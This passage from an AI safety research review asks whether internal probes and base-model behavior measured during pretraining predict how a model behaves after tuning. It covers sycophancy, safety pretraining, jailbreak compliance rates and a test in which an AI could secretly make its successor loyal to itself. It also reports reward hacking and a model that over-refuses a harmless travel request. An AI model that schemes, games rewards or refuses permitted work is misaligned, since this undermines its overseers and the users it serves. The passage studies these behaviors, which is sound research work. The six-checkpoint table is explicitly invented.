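
Barez and colleagues object that nearly all evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. Researchers typically study a finished model, work out which internal structure supports a behavior, and then look for that structure in earlier checkpoints, where it often appears before the behavior does. For example, the circuits that recall facts form while a model's factual knowledge is still on a plateau. But someone who had only the early checkpoints wouldn't have known which of many changing structures to watch, or how often a similar structure forms without a change in behavior.

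Suppose a researcher tracks 100 internal measures and 5 of them rise shortly before a model becomes sycophantic. In hindsight, all 5 seem like early warnings, but if such measures rise about as often at other times, the pattern is a coincidence. Retrospective studies rarely count these false alarms. Prospective studies have to, because researchers must state in advance which measure will predict what.

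Researchers have worked on predicting simpler outcomes in advance. The clearest example Barez and colleagues describe is memorization, where researchers use a smaller or partly trained model to predict whether the full model will memorize a given text. They also describe a predictor of reward hacking (getting high rewards in ways that make answers worse for users) that reached an AUROC of 0.82. It uses signals from the reinforcement learning run, such as how far the model has drifted, so it can't be used before post-training begins.

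By this standard, the study by Gupta and colleagues is retrospective. Chen and colleagues come closer to a prospective test because their forecaster had no access to outcomes for the test models or datasets, although those runs were already complete. Persona vectors can also flag fine-tuning data likely to induce a trait, so they could be tested in the same way.

A forecast based on one pretraining run might also not hold for another. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) compares Pythia models trained from different random seeds. According to a summary by Barez and colleagues, abilities generally appeared at similar stages and representations developed consistently, but some runs differed substantially. When an ability or representation appears in one run is therefore probably a fair guide to when it will appear in another, though a researcher with only one run can't tell whether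 it is an exception. The study covers only pretraining, and fine-tuning the same checkpoint with different seeds can add further variation.

### An illustration with six checkpoints

Public checkpoint series allow a direct test. A researcher could take six checkpoints of one model, measure a probe score on each, tune all six with the same recipe, and check whether the scores correlate with the tuned models' behavior. The numbers below are invented to show what could go wrong. The probe score is the AUROC of a sycophancy probe before tuning, and the flip rate is how often the tuned model switches to the answer a user suggests.

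| Tokens seen | Probe score | Flip rate after tuning | Probe score minus its trend | Flip rate minus its trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1T | 0.66 | 20% | +0.01 | −5 |
| 2T | 0.66 | 38% | −0.03 | +7 |
| 3T | 0.75 | 41% | +0.02 | +4 |
| 4T | 0.79 | 39% | +0.02 | −4 |
| 5T | 0.78 | 42% | −0.03 | −7 |
| 6T | 0.86 | 60% | +0.01 | +5 |

The correlation r between the probe score and the flip rate is 0.84. To test whether this could be chance, we compute

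t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

where n is the number of checkpoints. With six checkpoints, t has to exceed 2.776 for significance at the 5 percent level (two-sided). Solving for r gives

r > 2.776 / √(2.776² + 4) ≈ 0.81

So the invented result passes the test, but only because both quantities rise during pretraining. The last two columns show what remains after subtracting a straight-line trend from each. These remainders have zero correlation, so a checkpoint with an unusually high probe score for its age is no more likely to become sycophantic than the trend predicts. The number of tokens alone has a correlation of 0.88 with the flip rate, so it is a better predictor than the probe. Any other quantity that rises steadily, such as a score on a maths benchmark, could do about as well.

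The usual test assumes that the six points are independent, but neighboring checkpoints share most of their training. Subtracting the trend helps, but it uses up a degree of freedom, so with six checkpoints the remaining correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant.

They can also miss a real correlation. Suppose the probe perfectly tracks the part of the later behavior that depends on the checkpoint, but the random seed used in tuning causes half the variance in the measured flip rate. The expected correlation is then only √0.5, or 0.71, which isn't significant. Tuning each checkpoint four times and averaging the flip rates would raise it to 0.89.

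A better design compares models that have seen the same number of tokens, so a shared trend can't produce the correlation. The models could differ in their pretraining data or only in their random seeds. Pythia's original run and nine later runs would give ten models at the same step, and r would have to exceed only 0.63 to be statistically significant. The researcher would fix the probe, its layer and the expected direction of the effect before tuning, and compare the probe with each model's untuned answers. They would also have to tune all ten models and choose a behavior simple enough for small models to show.

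## Safety interventions during pretraining: do internal measures show an effect that survives tuning?

Some researchers have trained several models for the same number of tokens and given them all the same post-training, varying only the pretraining data or when they introduce it. Because the models see equal numbers of tokens, a shared trend over training can't explain the differences between them. If the tuned models differ by more than repeated runs of the same setup would, the change in pretraining caused the difference.

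This is stronger evidence that pretraining shapes the tuned model, but it doesn't show that probe scores can predict how. Suppose extra safety data raises a probe's score before tuning and lowers the rate of harmful answers after it. The data caused both changes, but perhaps through separate mechanisms, so another dataset might raise the score without making the tuned model safer. Researchers therefore need to train models on several versions of the data and check whether those with higher scores before tuning are also safer after it.

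### Safety data at four starting points

An experiment from January 2026 comes close to this design. The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20 percent of pretraining or after 60 percent, and gave one model none. Until the safety data was introduced, the models saw only text rated as safe, so the model without safety data is an example of strict filtering rather than ordinary pretraining.

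In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) created the safety data, which includes harmful web pages rewritten in a safer form, examples of refusals and texts for moral education. In some runs, the team also marked unsafe text with a harm tag.

The internal measure was a linear probe on the final layer's activation at the last token of each text. The researchers trained the probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts, labelled by GPT-4o-mini, and tested it on other texts. They then gave all models the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

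The models generated answers in two ways. Standard sampling draws each token from the most probable candidates. SafeBeam, from the earlier work by Maini and colleagues, keeps several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be immediately followed by the harm tag.

| Safety data starts | Probe score | Unsafe output of the base model, standard sampling | Safest model after maths fine-tuning |
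|---|---|---|---|
| At 0% | highest | in between | with SafeBeam |
| At 20% | in between | among the two lowest | with standard sampling |
| At 60% | in between | among the two lowest | |
| Never | lowest | highest | |

Models whose safety interventions started early still had higher probe scores after instruction tuning, but the effect was small. AUROC ranged from about 0.78 to 0.82 in the base models and from about 0.79 to 0.83 in the tuned ones. The team reports no probe scores after the maths fine-tuning, when the differences in behavior were clearest.

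Some of this small effect may be unrelated to safety. Unsafe web pages differ from safe ones in topic and vocabulary, and such differences were enough for a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts even in an untrained OLMo 3. These models' activations also have 2,048 dimensions, about twice the number of labeled examples. With so few examples, a probe's score can rise just because the distinction has become easier to find, as with the truth probes.

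### Does the probe score track later behavior?

Under standard sampling, the probe correctly ranked the model without safety data as the least safe, but it wrongly ranked the model with safety data from the start as the safest. That model produced more unsafe text than the models whose safety data began 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining.

A developer deciding when to start the safety intervention would have chosen better by counting the base models' unsafe completions than by relying on the probe. The base models were safest when the intervention started at 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and the pattern was similar after instruction tuning.

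The probe agrees better with SafeBeam, which worked best when the tags were present from the beginning. This agreement is less impressive than it looks. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation h with a vector for that token. Leaving out a normalization step, its score for the harm tag is

score of the tag = u · h

where u is the tag's vector. A linear probe computes w · h + b from the same activation. Training a model to predict the tag therefore directly teaches it to separate unsafe text at the place where the probe reads, and SafeBeam uses the model's score for the tag to choose among continuations. The probe and SafeBeam may both just reflect how well the model has learned to predict the tag. Without tags, an early start improved the probe score only slightly.

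The match is inconsistent even with SafeBeam. On prompts optimized to break refusals, SafeBeam was much more reliable in the models that started at 20 or 60 percent than in the one that started at 0.

Models that start on safety data earlier also get more of it. If the mixture stays the same once it begins, the four models train on it for 600, 480, 240 and 0 billion tokens. The probe score may depend more on the amount of safety data than on its timing. The amount alone can't explain why the two models with intermediate starting points produced the least unsafe text, though chance differences between runs might.

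The comparison has four independent conditions. The team repeated the probe training with five random seeds, but apparently ran each pretraining condition only once. The runs with and without tags aren't separate tests of the timing, since they share a schedule and most of their data. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Even if the models ranked in the same order on the probe and on later behavior, this wouldn't be conclusive, because two random rankings of four items are identical or exactly reversed 8 percent of the time.

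Adding pretraining conditions would take a lot of compute. One pretraining run took 32 H100 GPUs six to seven days, or about 4,600 to 5,400 GPU hours, whereas fine-tuning took about 16 GPU hours. Researchers could therefore repeat the fine-tuning many times with a small fraction of the compute needed for one pretraining run. That would reduce the noise in the measured behavior, but there would still be only four pretraining conditions.

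### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* tests a more specific idea, that a model asked to act as an AI assistant will behave as its training text says AI systems do. The team compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion. One was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed documents that mention AI or hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This filtering affected 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text with about 1 percent synthetic documents added, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

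The test has 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The team drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and wrote synthetic documents about the situations in those questions. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no documents about them, so these show whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

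| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Every question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50 percent. The value of 45 percent therefore doesn't show that ordinary web text makes a model choose badly. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to favor one position, so part of the gap between it and the filtered model may come from how well each handles the format. The effect of the documents about aligned AI is much too large to be explained this way, and it carried over to the textbook questions.

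After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model also trained on documents about aligned AI. The gap shrank from 36 to 25 points but survived. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points.

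Smaller differences between the base models didn't predict the tuned models' ranking. The model trained with documents about misaligned AI was the worst before post-training, but afterward it did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The team also tried adding documents about aligned AI only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Before post-training, this lowered misaligned choices on the article questions to 0.9 percent, compared with 9.2 percent when the documents were present throughout. After post-training, which included DPO, that advantage was gone, with rates of 15.2 percent for the late documents and 13.2 percent for documents throughout.

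The benefit of pretraining on documents about aligned AI lasted through further fine-tuning on harmless data. The team also tested whether pretraining on these documents would reduce emergent misalignment after narrowly harmful fine-tuning, and found no reduction. A good score before and after ordinary post-training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned after later fine-tuning.

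All of these measure behavior. The team took no internal measures, though they released the models partly so that others could probe and steer them. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, which was too much compute for the team to repeat any with another random seed. The eight versions of each prompt show how sensitive a model is to wording, but not how much a second model trained on the same data would differ.

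### A behavioral check that tuning undid

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows more starkly how a check on a base model can mislead. The researchers divided web text into segments of up to 100 words and added a safety reflection to each, a short verdict of either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. They also placed the end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict so that the model would learn to stop. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with and without these reflections.

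Before any tuning, the base models were given harmful requests written as unfinished texts. They produced the harmful continuation 9.9 percent of the time without reflections, 2.9 percent with them, and 1.0 percent in a version that also included short hints connecting neighboring segments. From these results, a developer would expect pretraining with reflections to produce a safer assistant.

Whether the effect survived depended on post-training. Li and colleagues compared models trained with reflections in pretraining only, post-training only, both, or neither. The table shows how often the tuned models complied in one test designed to get around refusals.

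| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 64% | 18% |
| Pretraining with reflections | 65% | 7% |

With ordinary post-training, the reflections in pretraining made no difference here, and in a similar test compliance rose from 36 to 60 percent. But when post-training continued the same practice, the reflections cut compliance by more than half. The base model had probably learned both to recognize unsafe text and to write a verdict and stop. Ordinary conversations contain no verdicts, so training on them would have broken the habit of writing verdicts, whether or not the model could still recognize unsafe text.

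The tests before and after tuning differ, so comparing their rates doesn't show how much of the original benefit was lost. The original kind of test would have been little use after tuning, because the tuned models refused nearly all direct harmful requests anyway.

### What output and activations can each reveal

Checking a base model's output measures a combination of what the model distinguishes and what it tends to write. The result is directly relevant to behavior, but post-training mainly changes what a model tends to write. A probe measures only whether the distinction can be read from the model's activations. In the reflection study, the two models with ordinary post-training had the same compliance, but a probe could have shown whether pretraining with reflections still made unsafe text easier to recognize.

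Li and colleagues have some evidence that including reflections in pretraining leaves models better able to recognize unsafe responses after tuning, although only in models whose post-training also included reflections. Models with reflections in both stages recognized 91 percent of the unsafe responses they were asked to judge, compared with 80 percent for models with reflections only in post-training. Because the models wrote these judgments themselves, the results show that they can use the distinction between safe and unsafe responses, which a probe alone couldn't establish.

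Good behavior can also hide something that a model has learned. In a further experiment, the team trained small models on invented drugs and their effects. They removed every statement that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it, but kept those that went from a drug to its effects. After tuning, the model refused direct requests for a drug that causes harm. Yet after more fine-tuning on harmless questions, it answered 43 percent of the harmful ones correctly, so it had evidently worked out the unseen reverse connection. Its earlier refusals gave no sign of this. A probe might have detected it, if it could identify the right drug from the activations while the model refused.

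A low rate of harmful output can also mean that a model refuses too much. Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, a public model pretrained with the methods of Maini and colleagues, and found that it declined to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style. It scored 13 percent on an instruction-following test, while their own model without reflections scored 27 percent after a sixth of the pretraining. Counting harmful completions or probing for unsafe text would not reveal excessive refusal, so a check before tuning should also include harmless prompts.

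Internal measures would be most useful when a base model's output wrongly predicts how it will behave after tuning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, before tuning, the model pretrained with documents about misaligned AI made more misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, but it did better after tuning. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. If so, a probe should separate descriptions of aligned and misaligned AI behavior better in the base model that saw those documents than in the one trained on ordinary text.

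Researchers could run a broader test on the study's models with little extra work. The team reports misalignment rates for eleven base models, so researchers could compare how well a probe score and the base model's own answers predict the rate after tuning. But the eleven models come from only five separate pretraining runs, and with five independent points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.
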